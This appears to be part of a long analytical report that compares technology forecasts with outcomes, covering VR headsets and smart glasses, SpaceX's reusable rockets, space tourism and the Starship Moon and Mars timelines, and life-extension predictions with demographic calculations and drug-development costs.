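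Developers also make little software for a small audience. If 5% of 20 million active users buy a $30 game, the developer earns $30 million before the store takes its share, while a big-budget console game can cost more than $100 million to make. Without such games, people have less reason to return to their headsets. A small audience hurts social apps even more directly, because they are useless to people whose friends have stopped logging in.

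Business demand for headsets has been steadier than consumer demand. Counterpoint Research found that it held up in 2026 and that robotics companies were buying headsets to control robots remotely and collect data. Employees who need a headset for a particular job will keep using it even if it is uncomfortable.

### The Vision Pro and the turn to smart glasses

Poor screens and clumsy controls were probably not the main obstacle to mass use, because Apple's Vision Pro improved both and still did not achieve it. Released in February 2024 at $3,499, the headset was sharper than any Quest and let wearers select things by looking at them. But it fell short of Apple's initial sales expectations, according to Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Apple made 2.6% of the mixed-reality headsets shipped.

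This was an imperfect test, because the price and weight would have put off many buyers however good the screen was. Samsung's Galaxy XR was a fairer one. It has a similar screen, weighs less and launched at about half the price, yet it hasn't gained much of a market either. But it still costs several times as much as a Quest, and no company has tried selling a headset of this quality for $300.

Consumers have been buying much simpler devices instead. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, and most models have no display. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs of smart glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026, 167% more than a year earlier. That is well above Omdia's count of headsets for the whole first half. Glasses without displays are worse than the 2016 Rift by Abrash's measures, which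 include pixels per degree, but people can wear them all day while they do other things.

Growth in smart eyewear may be slowing. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports that IDC counted 3.5 million units in the second quarter, with the first decline in China. Four quarters at that rate would total about 14 million. Even if that count excludes all headsets and display glasses, adding them would bring the total to only about a sixth of Goldman's base case, a year after its deadline.

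### Late or wrong

Defenders of VR argue that the forecasts were early rather than mistaken. In his 2018 talk, Abrash told the story of Steve Jobs seeing an early personal computer at a Xerox research centre in 1979. Jobs later said it was obvious within ten minutes that all computers would one day work that way, though people could argue about how many years it would take. Abrash then described a light, stylish visor with a 200-degree view and a picture as sharp as human sight, and said people would use it every day if it existed. Nobody has built that visor, so slow sales of today's headsets can't disprove his claim.

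This is a reasonable defence of Abrash, because the predictions he put dates on were about hardware. It doesn't apply to Goldman or IDC, which forecast sales of the headsets that companies would have by 2020 and 2025. The story about Jobs is also an example chosen because it ended in success. 3D television impressed plenty of people when they first saw it too, and manufacturers stopped making the sets within a decade.

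Driverless taxis were late too, but Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months once the service worked. Headsets have also improved, yet shipments are well below their 2021 peak. Omdia expects growth to return in 2028, but only if Apple introduces a cheaper Vision Pro. If growth does return and owners keep using their headsets, the defenders will have a much better case.

Smart glasses could still become the platform after mobile that Zuckerberg wanted in 2014. But counting them as a success for VR would change the meaning of the forecast, because they succeed by leaving out the virtual world. Glasses with screens are the closest to a compromise between smart glasses and VR headsets. Omdia expects shipments of the kind that plugs into a phone or computer to rise from 900,000 this year to 3.8 million in 2030. That figure would be about a third of the number of headsets sold in 2021.

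## Space: reusable rockets, tourism and Mars

SpaceX, like headset makers, struggled to find regular demand for its product, because few organisations need to launch a satellite in any given week. It solved the problem by becoming its own largest customer, and its Falcon 9 rocket now flies far more often than any other modern rocket. But SpaceX is years behind its own schedule for Mars, and space tourism companies have carried a tiny fraction of the passengers that analysts predicted in 2002.

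### What SpaceX and its critics expected of reuse

A Falcon 9 has two stages. The first, called the booster, lifts the rocket for about two and a half minutes and then drops away, and the smaller second stage carries the satellite into orbit. Launch companies used to let their boosters fall into the sea and build new ones. In September 2011 Musk announced that SpaceX would try to land and reuse both stages. He said that rockets as reusable as aircraft could make access to space up to 100 times cheaper.

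Critics who doubted reusable rockets had a good precedent in NASA's Space Shuttle, which was largely reusable but which technicians spent months inspecting and repairing between flights. NASA had hoped to fly it dozens of times a year but never managed more than nine. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leading seller of commercial launches, called reusability a dream. United Launch Alliance, SpaceX's main American competitor, thought that landing boosters was possible but might not save money. It calculated that each booster would have to fly about ten times, on average, to make up for the cost of repairs and the payload lost to carrying landing fuel.

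Musk sometimes attached probabilities to his forecasts. In October 2014 he said there was an 80–90% chance that SpaceX would land and refly a booster from one of the next year's launches. SpaceX first landed one in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017, about 17 months after his deadline. He also gave even odds for the first landing attempt on a ship, then admitted he had more or less made up the number.

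SpaceX was therefore late by its own schedule and never reused Falcon 9's second stage, but its critics were more wrong. According to Brooks, a typical booster now flies more than 20 times, twice the number United Launch Alliance thought necessary.

### Falcon 9's growth year by year

SpaceX had made 46 Falcon 9 launches by the end of 2017 and 582 by the end of 2025. Brooks describes this as growth of 38% a year, but that is growth in the running total of launches since 2010. The total would not fall even if SpaceX stopped flying, so the annual counts show more clearly how the business grew.

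| Year | Launches that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 | 46 |
| 2018 | 20 | 66 |
| 2019 | 11 | 77 |
| 2020 | 26 | 103 |
| 2021 | 31 | 134 |
| 2022 | 60 | 194 |
| 2023 | 91 | 285 |
| 2024 | 132 | 417 |
| 2025 | 165 | 582 |

Annual launches rose about ninefold in eight years, or 32% a year on average. They fell by almost half in 2019 and nearly doubled in 2022. In 2025 annual launches grew by only 25%, while the cumulative total grew by 40%.

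Falcon 9 launches may fall in 2026. *Sequel to Space Race Gets Real* (SunkenCiv, 2026), which summarises a video by the space commentator Scott Manley, dates the 700th launch to 31 October. That implies 118 launches in ten months, or about 142 in a full year. This would be the first annual decline since 2019, though the cumulative total would grow by almost a quarter.

### Cost, price and price per kilogram

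People often say that reuse made spaceflight cheap, but what a launch costs SpaceX and what customers pay have changed by very different amounts.

In 2020 a SpaceX manager said that launching a Falcon 9 with a used booster cost the company about $28 million in all. Musk gave a figure of about $15 million that year, but he was counting only the extra cost of one more flight. The list price for customers was about $62 million, up from about $56 million in 2013, before SpaceX had landed a booster. By 2024 it was about $70 million. Allowing for inflation, customers were paying nearly as much as before, and SpaceX kept most of the savings.

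The drop in price per kilogram is much larger when measured against older rockets. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that Falcon 9 customers paid about $2,700 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. The average for launches between 1970 and 2000 was about $18,500, and the Space Shuttle cost about $54,500.

The $2,700 figure is too low for a reusable rocket. It comes from dividing the price of a launch that recovers the booster by 22.8 tonnes, a load Falcon 9 can lift only if SpaceX discards the booster. With a more realistic 17 tonnes, the price is about $3,650 per kilogram, still only a fifth of the earlier average.

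Most of that reduction came before reuse. The Falcon 9 of 2013 could lift about 13 tonnes for $56 million, or roughly $4,300 per kilogram. SpaceX undercut older rockets by designing a simple one and building most of it in its own factory. Musk's forecast that boosters would fly again came true, but prices are nowhere near 100 times lower.

The savings mattered more for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. SpaceX pays the internal cost instead of the list price when it launches its own satellites, so it could build a network that would have cost anyone else far more. Brooks reports that SpaceX has been its own customer on about half of all Falcon 9 launches.

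Those extra launches also make reuse more worthwhile. At the 2019 rate of 11 launches a year, one booster that flies 20 times could handle every launch for almost two years, and the factory would have little to build. At 165 launches a year, SpaceX would need at least eight new boosters a year and would spread the cost of the factory and repair crews over many more flights.

### Practice on paid missions

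SpaceX could risk crashing boosters in landing attempts because what happens to a booster doesn't affect the satellite once the second stage has separated. The customer had already paid for the rocket, and any other launch company would have let the booster fall into the sea. Landing attempts required legs, steering fins and spare fuel, which slightly reduced what the rocket could carry.

SpaceX repeatedly tried to recover its Falcon 9 boosters after launch. On the first two flights, in 2010, it tried parachutes, but the boosters broke up on the way down. From 2013 it relit the engines to slow the fall and aimed for open water. In January 2015 a booster reached a landing ship but smashed into the deck because its fins had run out of hydraulic fluid. Three months later another came down on the ship and tipped over after a valve responded too slowly. Both 2015 missions still delivered their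 cargo to the International Space Station.

Each crash gave the engineers a specific fault to fix before the next launch, often within weeks. Ten dedicated test flights at $60 million each would have cost $600 million. Waymo could not test its taxis this way, because a passenger is still in the car when something difficult happens.

### Space tourism

In October 2002 the consulting firm Futron published a forecast in *Space Tourism Market Study* (Beard and Starzyk, 2002), based on a poll of wealthy Americans. SpaceNews' *Orbital Space Travel & Destinations together with Suborbital Space Travel* reports its main result, that by 2021 more than 15,000 people a year could be taking suborbital flights and spending over $700 million on them. A suborbital flight goes up to the edge of space and comes down within minutes. *Space tourism could become billion-dollar industry in 20 years* (2002) adds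 that Futron expected another 60 passengers a year to go into orbit.

In 2021 Blue Origin, a rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, flew 14 people on three suborbital launches. Virgin Galactic flew its founder, Richard Branson, with three employees and two pilots. Together the companies flew about 20 people, 1/750 of the number forecast, and several of them had not bought a ticket. New Space Economy, a news and analysis site, counts 22 paying customers for suborbital and orbital trips between 2001 and 2021.

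Futron's forecast for orbital flights was much more accurate than its suborbital forecast, although reaching orbit is far harder. Futron expected 60 orbital tourists in 2021, and Brooks lists eight, four on Russian spacecraft and four on a SpaceX capsule. Governments had already paid to develop both spacecraft for their own astronauts, so tourists only had to buy seats. The suborbital companies had to develop new vehicles for a market that did not yet exist.

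*Suborbital Space Tourism Revisited*, Futron's 2006 follow-up, explained that the forecast covered how many people would want to fly if flights were available, not how many would fly. Futron's figures also imply a ticket price of about $47,000. Deloitte's *The commercialization of LEO* reports that Virgin Galactic charged up to $450,000 in 2021 and had about 700 reservations. Those reservations would have filled only 17 days of the traffic Futron forecast, but because the price was nearly ten times as high, they don't show that the poll was wrong about demand. The larger mistake was expecting cheap, frequent flights to be available by 2021.

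Virgin Galactic repeatedly underestimated how long it would take to start flying tourists. When Branson founded the company in 2004, he expected flights to begin in 2007. By 2006 several companies were selling tickets for flights before the end of the decade, according to *Suborbital Space Tourism Revisited*. In 2013 Branson said he would fly that Christmas, and in 2014 he moved the date to early 2015. Paying customers first flew in 2023, 16 years after the original date.

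Accidents caused part of the delay. An explosion during a ground test killed three workers in 2007, and Virgin Galactic's vehicle broke up during a test flight in October 2014, killing the co-pilot. The vehicle needs pilots, so every test flight put people at risk, and the company couldn't practise on paid missions because customers would have been on board.

The space tourism market is still tiny. Brooks reports that Blue Origin flew 42 people in 2025, six on each of seven flights, but has since paused flights. Virgin Galactic stopped flying in 2024 to build a new generation of vehicles and rolled out the first one in autumn 2026.

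### Dates for the Moon and Mars

SpaceX's plans for Mars depend on Starship, a much larger rocket whose two stages are both meant to land and fly again. In 2017 the company aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and send people in 2024. NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon also depends on Starship. In 2019 the US government announced a 2024 date for the landing, and in 2021 NASA chose a version of Starship as the lander.

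| Event | First date | Later dates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship reaches orbit | Early 2020 | Repeatedly postponed | Achieved in September 2026 |
| Starship transfers fuel to another ship | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not yet done |
| Astronauts land on the Moon | 2024 | 2025, late 2026, mid-2027 | Planned for 2028 |
| Cargo lands on Mars | 2022 | Launch in 2026 | Not launched |
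| People fly to Mars | 2024 | 2028 | No firm date |

Some of these revisions came shortly before further delays. In November 2024, Scientific American still gave late 2026 as the date of the Moon landing, and Space War reported that Musk hoped to launch the first uncrewed ships to Mars as early as 2026. By May 2026, SpaceX was taking reservations for private trips to Mars, and the bitcoin investor Chun Wang had announced that he would be on the first one. NPR's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) notes that nobody gave a date or price.

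### Why a small delay to Mars becomes a large one

Spacecraft can reach Mars efficiently only when the two planets are in the right positions. Earth goes around the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth catches up with Mars and overtakes it at regular intervals:

1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months

Each launch window to Mars lasts weeks or a few months. If engineers finish a ship one month after a window closes, they have to wait about two more years to launch it. The current window is closing, and the next opens around the end of 2028. Crews are supposed to follow only after cargo has landed safely, so even without further delays at SpaceX, their earliest window would be in early 2031.

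The launch windows also slow learning. If a cargo ship crashes on Mars, engineers can fix the fault in a few months but must wait for the next window to test the repair. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX would launch about 350 Falcon 9s in the meantime.

### Why the lunar lander needs so much fuel

Starship's lunar lander is also the second stage of the rocket that launches it, so it uses most of its fuel getting into orbit. SpaceX plans to refill it there from other Starships that serve as tankers.

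The amount of fuel depends on how much the ship must change its speed:

full mass ÷ empty mass = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here Δv is the total change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the engine's exhaust. Flying from low Earth orbit to the Moon, landing and returning to lunar orbit requires a Δv of roughly 9 kilometres per second. Starship's exhaust leaves at about 3.7 kilometres per second, so the fuelled lander must weigh about 11.4 times as much as the empty one. If the empty lander weighs 100 tonnes, it needs about 1,040 tonnes of fuel and liquid oxygen.

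Filling the lander takes seven flights if each tanker can deliver 150 tonnes, 11 if it can deliver 100, and 21 if it can deliver 50. Differences in tanker capacity may explain why estimates vary so widely. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, reports that Musk expects six or eight launches, while Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, has suggested it could take as many as 22. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, confirms that the number is still unknown and that the plan now includes refuelling in two separate orbits.

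Slow launches would increase the number further, because the methane and oxygen are extremely cold and gradually evaporate. The longer the tankers take, the more they have to replace.

Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, as Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) points out, so Brooks wasn't quite right when he wrote in January 2026 that nobody had ever transferred liquid fuel in space. Starship has also moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks. But no one has docked two huge ships and pumped hundreds of tonnes of supercold liquid from one to the other.

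### Where Starship and Artemis stand

On 28 September 2019 Musk said he wanted Starship to reach orbit within six months. It took exactly seven years, reaching orbit on 28 September 2026 and releasing 26 Starlink satellites. On the next flight, in November, it released another 26 and made 14 orbits. The launch tower then caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). SpaceX had caught the booster on three earlier flights and hoped to do so again, but this one came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

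SpaceX has reused boosters on two Starship flights but has not shown that it can relaunch either stage quickly. Even so, Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* Starship flew four times in the first eleven months of 2026. To reach his target, SpaceX would have to increase launches about sevenfold every year for four years, whereas Falcon 9 launches grew by an average of 32% a year. SpaceX's president said in November 2024 that she wouldn't be surprised by 400 Starship launches within four years, but there were about ten in the first two years.

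NASA has made progress with its own rocket and capsule. In April 2026, Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to travel that far since 1972. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit in 2027. Artemis IV is now due to make the program's first landing in 2028, and NASA hopes to make a second that year.

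NASA's inspector general found in March that SpaceX would have missed the previous landing date of June 2027. The inspector general could not yet tell whether SpaceX would meet the new date (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026) summarises the audit). Fuel is one difficulty, and another is that the lander, which is as tall as a 14-storey building, could tip over on rough ground. Astronauts will also depend on a single elevator to get back to the cabin, but SpaceX does not have to include it in the uncrewed test landing.

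In October NASA officials said the Earth-orbit test was on track for mid-2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). NASA will not choose between Starship and Blue Origin's rival lander until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Having two candidates improves the chance of a landing in 2028, but Blue Origin's crewed lander also needs refuelling in space, and neither company has landed an uncrewed version on the Moon. A landing in 2029 or later seems more likely.

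### Why booster reuse succeeded and the other plans fell behind

SpaceX solved Falcon 9's problems roughly one at a time. It first built a fairly conventional rocket that customers would pay to use, so it would still have had a rocket to sell if landing had proved impossible. Then it learned to land the booster, then to fly it again, and then to shorten the time between flights.

Starship needs a new engine, a reusable heat shield, landings without legs and refuelling in orbit, and the Moon version also needs life support and a way to land safely on rough ground. The Moon mission can't go ahead until nearly all of this works. If six independent developments each had an 80% chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were, so a manager could be fairly confident about every part of the schedule and still probably miss the date.

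Tackling fewer new problems isn't enough by itself. NASA built the Artemis rocket largely from Space Shuttle engines and boosters, and it worked on its first flight. But that flight came in 2022, about six years after the deadline Congress had set, and the second came more than three years later. With so few flights, NASA had little chance to learn from experience or spread its costs.

Customers mattered because they paid for Falcon 9's flights before SpaceX had perfected reuse. NASA bought cargo deliveries, satellite operators bought launches, and Starlink later required more launches than both. Virgin Galactic had hundreds of customers waiting, but it couldn't fly them until its vehicle was safe. Nobody yet needs regular deliveries to Mars, so SpaceX has to fund that development from its other businesses.

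This comparison covers only a few projects, and the same people ran two of them, so it can't show how much each factor mattered. Technical difficulty is a simpler explanation that fits reusable rockets and Mars, since landing a booster is easier than landing people on Mars. It doesn't explain why suborbital tourism, which is technically easier than launching satellites, fell so far short of its forecast.

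Starlink may now help Starship as it helped Falcon 9. Both of Starship's orbital flights released satellites that SpaceX wanted in space anyway, so its engineers can practise catching and reusing the ships on useful missions. Launching satellites doesn't require refuelling in orbit, so SpaceX could be flying Starship every week while its Moon and Mars missions are still being delayed.

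## Life extension: forecasts of rapidly lengthening lives

Researchers who want to lengthen human lives may wait decades to learn whether a treatment works, while SpaceX's engineers know within minutes whether a booster has landed. Despite this slow feedback, two well-known forecasters predicted in the early 2000s that medicine could soon add years to people's lives faster than they aged.

### Kurzweil's and de Grey's dates

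In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil said medicine was adding almost half a year to human life every year and predicted that it would add "more than a year every year within ten years". He later explained that he meant remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that people have at least as long to live on each birthday as on the one before.

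Luu points out that Kurzweil's starting figure was too high. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the world's gain came from reducing causes of early death that richer countries had already brought under control. American life expectancy rose by less than two years in the decade to 2011. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date to 2029, 18 years later than the date he had given 15 years earlier. He has hardly moved it since, but he has weakened the claim. In an article for Fortune, he expects only "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030. That forecast will be hard to score, because a defender could attribute any death to a lack of diligence.

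Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, compared growing old to walking off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the fall if it is weak but carries the wearer upwards if it is strong. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) expected human treatments to take at least 25 years and possibly 100, but he was more confident about mice. He wanted scientists to treble the remaining lifespan of healthy mice that had lived two-thirds of their normal lives. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. He thought this was highly likely within ten years with funding of perhaps $100 million a year.

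Late in 2004, de Grey told the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. Fight Aging!'s *The Thousand Year Life Span* quotes the same remark from 2011, when a 60-year-old would have been born in about 1951 rather than about 1944.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Medicine adds more than a year of life every year | 2011 | Missed |
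| Kurzweil, 2016 | The same | 2029 | Open |
| De Grey, 2004 | Middle-aged mice live three times as long as they had left | 2014, with funding | Missed, but the funding never came |
| De Grey, 2004 | Effective rejuvenation treatments for people | 2029 at the earliest, perhaps 2104 | Open |
| De Grey, 2011 | Medicines that repair the damage of ageing | 2031 to 2041 | Open |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of longevity escape velocity | 2036 | Open |

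De Grey's foundation had a few million dollars a year for research, so nobody knows what $100 million would have achieved. His 2021 forecast is the only one in the table with a stated probability, so no other forecast there could receive a Brier score.

### The case for repair

In 2004 many researchers were looking for drugs that imitate caloric restriction, a permanently reduced diet that lengthens the lives of mice, rats and dogs. They hoped to extend human life by about 20%. De Grey expected much less. He thought evolution had given long-lived species a smaller proportional response to hunger, so people might gain little more than the number of months a mouse does.

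De Grey proposed repairing age-related damage instead of slowing its build-up. He argued that the chemistry that keeps a body alive also produces waste and faults, which do little harm until they have built up for decades. Doctors could therefore leave the chemistry alone and repair the damage from time to time, as a mechanic keeps an old car running. He sorted the damage into seven categories, including lost cells, worn-out cells that do not die, and waste that cells can't digest. He named the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS.

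The first repairs could be crude. If they added 30% to healthy life, the first patients would gain about 20 years, during which researchers could develop better repairs for the remaining damage. Someone aged 50 when the first treatments arrived might live to receive the second and third, while someone aged 85 probably would not.

In 2005, 28 researchers on ageing replied that nobody had shown that any SENS proposal extended the life of any organism. *Technology Review* then offered a prize to anyone who could show that SENS was unworthy of serious discussion. The judges included Rodney Brooks and the geneticist Craig Venter, who wrote that the critics hadn't shown this, but that SENS's supporters hadn't made a compelling case either. Live Science reports that the magazine paid half the prize to Preston Estep and his colleagues for their effort. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), Estep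 objected to the verdict. He called SENS pseudoscience and explained that an untested plan that mixed real science with speculation was extremely difficult to disprove.

*SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) summarises more specific objections from other critics. Éric Le Bourg argues that nobody has demonstrated the repairs in complex animals, and that those who propose them must prove they work. Suresh Rattan argues that a body's capacity to maintain itself has built-in limits. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González add that supporters of SENS tend to blame weak evidence on a lack of money, which makes the programme hard to refute.

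There is now good evidence for one of the plan's seven repairs. In 2016 researchers genetically engineered mice so that the animals' worn-out cells could be killed on command, and killing those cells raised median lifespan by about a quarter. The method wouldn't work in people. De Grey's larger claim, that each generation of treatments will arrive in time to help patients who received the previous one, remains untested, and it would require researchers to learn what kills people at 130 before anyone had reached that age.

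### What escape velocity requires

From about age 30 to 90, a person's risk of dying within a year rises by roughly 9% with each year of age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825. If medicine also lowers the risk at every age by a steady proportion each year, the risk for someone aged x in year t is:

risk = A · e^(bx) · e^(−rt)

Here A sets the general level of risk, b is the rate at which it rises with age, and r is the rate at which medical progress lowers it. A 9% rise per year of age means b is ln(1.09), or about 0.086.

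A person's age and the calendar advance together. Someone aged x₀ at the start will be x₀ + t after t years, so that person's own risk is:

risk = A · e^(bx₀) · e^((b − r)t)

If a person's risk of death rises by 9% with each year of age, death rates at every age must fall by about 8.3% a year to keep that risk level, because 1 ÷ 1.09 is 0.917. With a smaller yearly fall, the person's risk still rises, but more slowly. De Grey rounded both the rise with age and the necessary fall to 10%.

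By the same formula, when a year of progress lowers all death rates by a given percentage, everyone's risk of death falls to what it previously was for people r/b years younger. A 70-year-old, for example, then has the former risk of someone slightly younger.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly change in an ageing person's own risk | Life gained per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises 9% | None |
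| 1% | Rises 7.9% | 1.4 months |
| 2% | Rises 6.8% | 2.8 months |
| 8.3% | Level | 12 months |
| 10% | Falls 1.9% | 14.7 months |

Age-adjusted American death rates fell by about 1% a year over the twentieth century, and by about 2% a year in the best periods. For Kurzweil's forecast to come true, progress therefore had to become four to eight times faster within ten years and then continue at that speed.

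A single medical breakthrough would add fewer years of life than people might expect. Even halving the risk of death at every age would add only about eight years, because the risk doubles about every eight years. Curing diseases that together cause a fifth of all deaths would add about 2.6 years. To keep a person's risk constant from age 50 to 90, medicine would have to cut the death rate of 90-year-olds to about one thirty-first of its original level.

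Even at escape velocity, many people would die fairly soon. A 50-year-old American has about a 0.4% risk of dying each year. If that risk never rose, the person would live another 250 years on average. An 80-year-old's risk is about 5%, and if it stayed there, the person would live only about 20 more years on average.

De Grey claimed that the first 1,000-year-old would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first 150-year-old. The formula supports this if his assumption holds. If death rates start falling by 10% a year today and never stop, a 90-year-old has about a 1% chance of reaching 150, and an 86-year-old has about the same chance of reaching 1,000, because anyone who survives the first few decades is in less danger every year. If death rates fall by 8.3% a year, the ages are 83 for reaching 150 and 52 for reaching 1,000. The small gap therefore depends on death rates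 falling slightly faster than ageing raises them for nine centuries, and on fatal accidents falling as fast as deaths from disease.

Medicine could also slow ageing itself, which would lower b. If risk rose by 6% a year after age 50 instead of 9%, a 90-year-old would face a third of the usual risk. But the gains so far seem to have come from lowering the general level of risk. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*, describes the biologist Susan Alberts's comparisons of other primates. Alberts concludes that life expectancy can keep rising but that we probably can't slow the rate of ageing.

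### Steady gains or slowing ones

Demographers have been arguing about much smaller gains. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year since 1840. This record rose by about three months per year for 160 years, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly announced that life expectancy was close to its ceiling, but the record passed each proposed ceiling, on average, about five years after publication. In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that 50-year-olds were unlikely to live more than another 35 years on average, a figure Japanese women passed in 1996.

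Later demographers questioned how straight the line was. Norway's early death registers were incomplete, and the New Zealand figures left out the Māori and covered a small, selective population of immigrants. Without these data, progress seems to have alternated between faster and slower periods.

In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year. Gains had slowed in almost all of these populations, and in most they had dropped below 0.2 years per year. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports their estimate that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. Olshansky's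 team also calculated that if Japan had lasting radical life extension, 6% of women there would live to 150.

Gains in life expectancy have slowed partly because rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, compared with about nine for an 80-year-old. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and traced more than half of the slowdown to death rates under age five. This kind of slowdown isn't evidence that older people have reached a biological limit.

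National averages also hide regions where life expectancy is still rising. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracked 450 regions in 13 Western European countries. The table gives the yearly gain in life expectancy at birth.

| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region each year | 64 days | 96 days | 56 days | 48 days |
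| Top tenth | 90 days | 77 days | 60 days | 44 days |
| Average | 101 days | 65 days | 72 days | 40 days |
| Bottom tenth | 129 days | 59 days | 94 days | 39 days |

Gains in life expectancy slowed much less in the top tenth than in the bottom tenth, and the record for men rose faster than before. Bonnet and colleagues link the general slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74, many of which existing medicine could prevent. Olshansky is right that gains have slowed, but these figures don't show that life expectancy has reached a ceiling.

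None of this supports Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity, which requires life expectancy to rise by roughly 365 days a year, nearly three times the best figure in the table. Even Oeppen and Vaupel, the optimists in this debate, found a rate too low to count as radical by Olshansky's definition.

### A bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund. They doubled their stakes in 2016. If anyone reaches 150 by 2150 and is still mentally able to hold a simple conversation, Austad's heirs will collect the money. Otherwise it will go to Olshansky's heirs. At 10% a year, the original $300 would grow to about $490 million by 2150.

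The longest confirmed life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. After about 105, the risk of death seems to level off at around 50% a year. At that rate, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is about one in a trillion, so Austad needs a treatment that changes how people age. There is plenty of time to develop one, since a person born in 2000 won't turn 110 until 2110, and only one person has to reach 150 for him to win. His bet is far more modest than Kurzweil's forecast. Both men could easily be wrong about when a breakthrough will come, and Austad could still win.

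### Waiting for people to die

A mouse lives for two and a half to three years, so a lifespan experiment takes three or four years including preparation. In the 22 years since de Grey's essay, one laboratory could have run about six such experiments in sequence, using the results of each to design the next. SpaceX has launched Falcon 9 more than 600 times in less time. Laboratories can test many drugs in parallel, but they still have to wait years for the results before using them to design another experiment.

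Human trials are slower, but some can give an answer within five years. Suppose a drug lowers death rates by 20%, which adds about 2.6 years of life. Researchers give it to 5,000 people in their late sixties and a placebo to another 5,000. If the normal risk of death is 1.5% a year, about 360 people on the placebo and 290 on the drug would die within five years, a large enough difference to be convincing. But the trial would not show whether taking the drug from age 40 adds 20 years. Researchers would have to wait four or five decades to learn that.

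Even short trials are hard to fund. Around 2015, researchers proposed a six-year trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. Ten years later they were still looking for most of the money. Metformin is a cheap generic, so no company would profit much if the trial succeeded, and regulators normally approve drugs for particular diseases rather than for slowing aging.

Researchers could learn faster from a surrogate measure, something they can observe early that predicts survival later. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which use chemical marks on DNA to estimate how fast someone is ageing. Scientists can quickly check whether a clock predicts deaths by testing blood samples taken decades ago and seeing which donors have since died. But a clock that predicts deaths among untreated people may not detect whether a treatment works. In a two-year trial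 in which volunteers cut their calories by about 12%, one clock indicated that they were ageing 2–3% more slowly, while two others showed no effect.

Doctors have reason to be careful with surrogate measures. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

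### Eroom's law

Kurzweil expected genomics and computer-aided drug design to speed up medicine, and the tools improved about as much as he hoped. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, but new drugs still became more expensive.

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, after adjusting for inflation. An approved drug therefore cost about 80 times as much to develop as one had 60 years earlier. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

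They suggested several causes. A new drug must do better than existing ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies also came to rely on screening many molecules against a single target in the body, which is fast but may be worse at predicting what helps patients.

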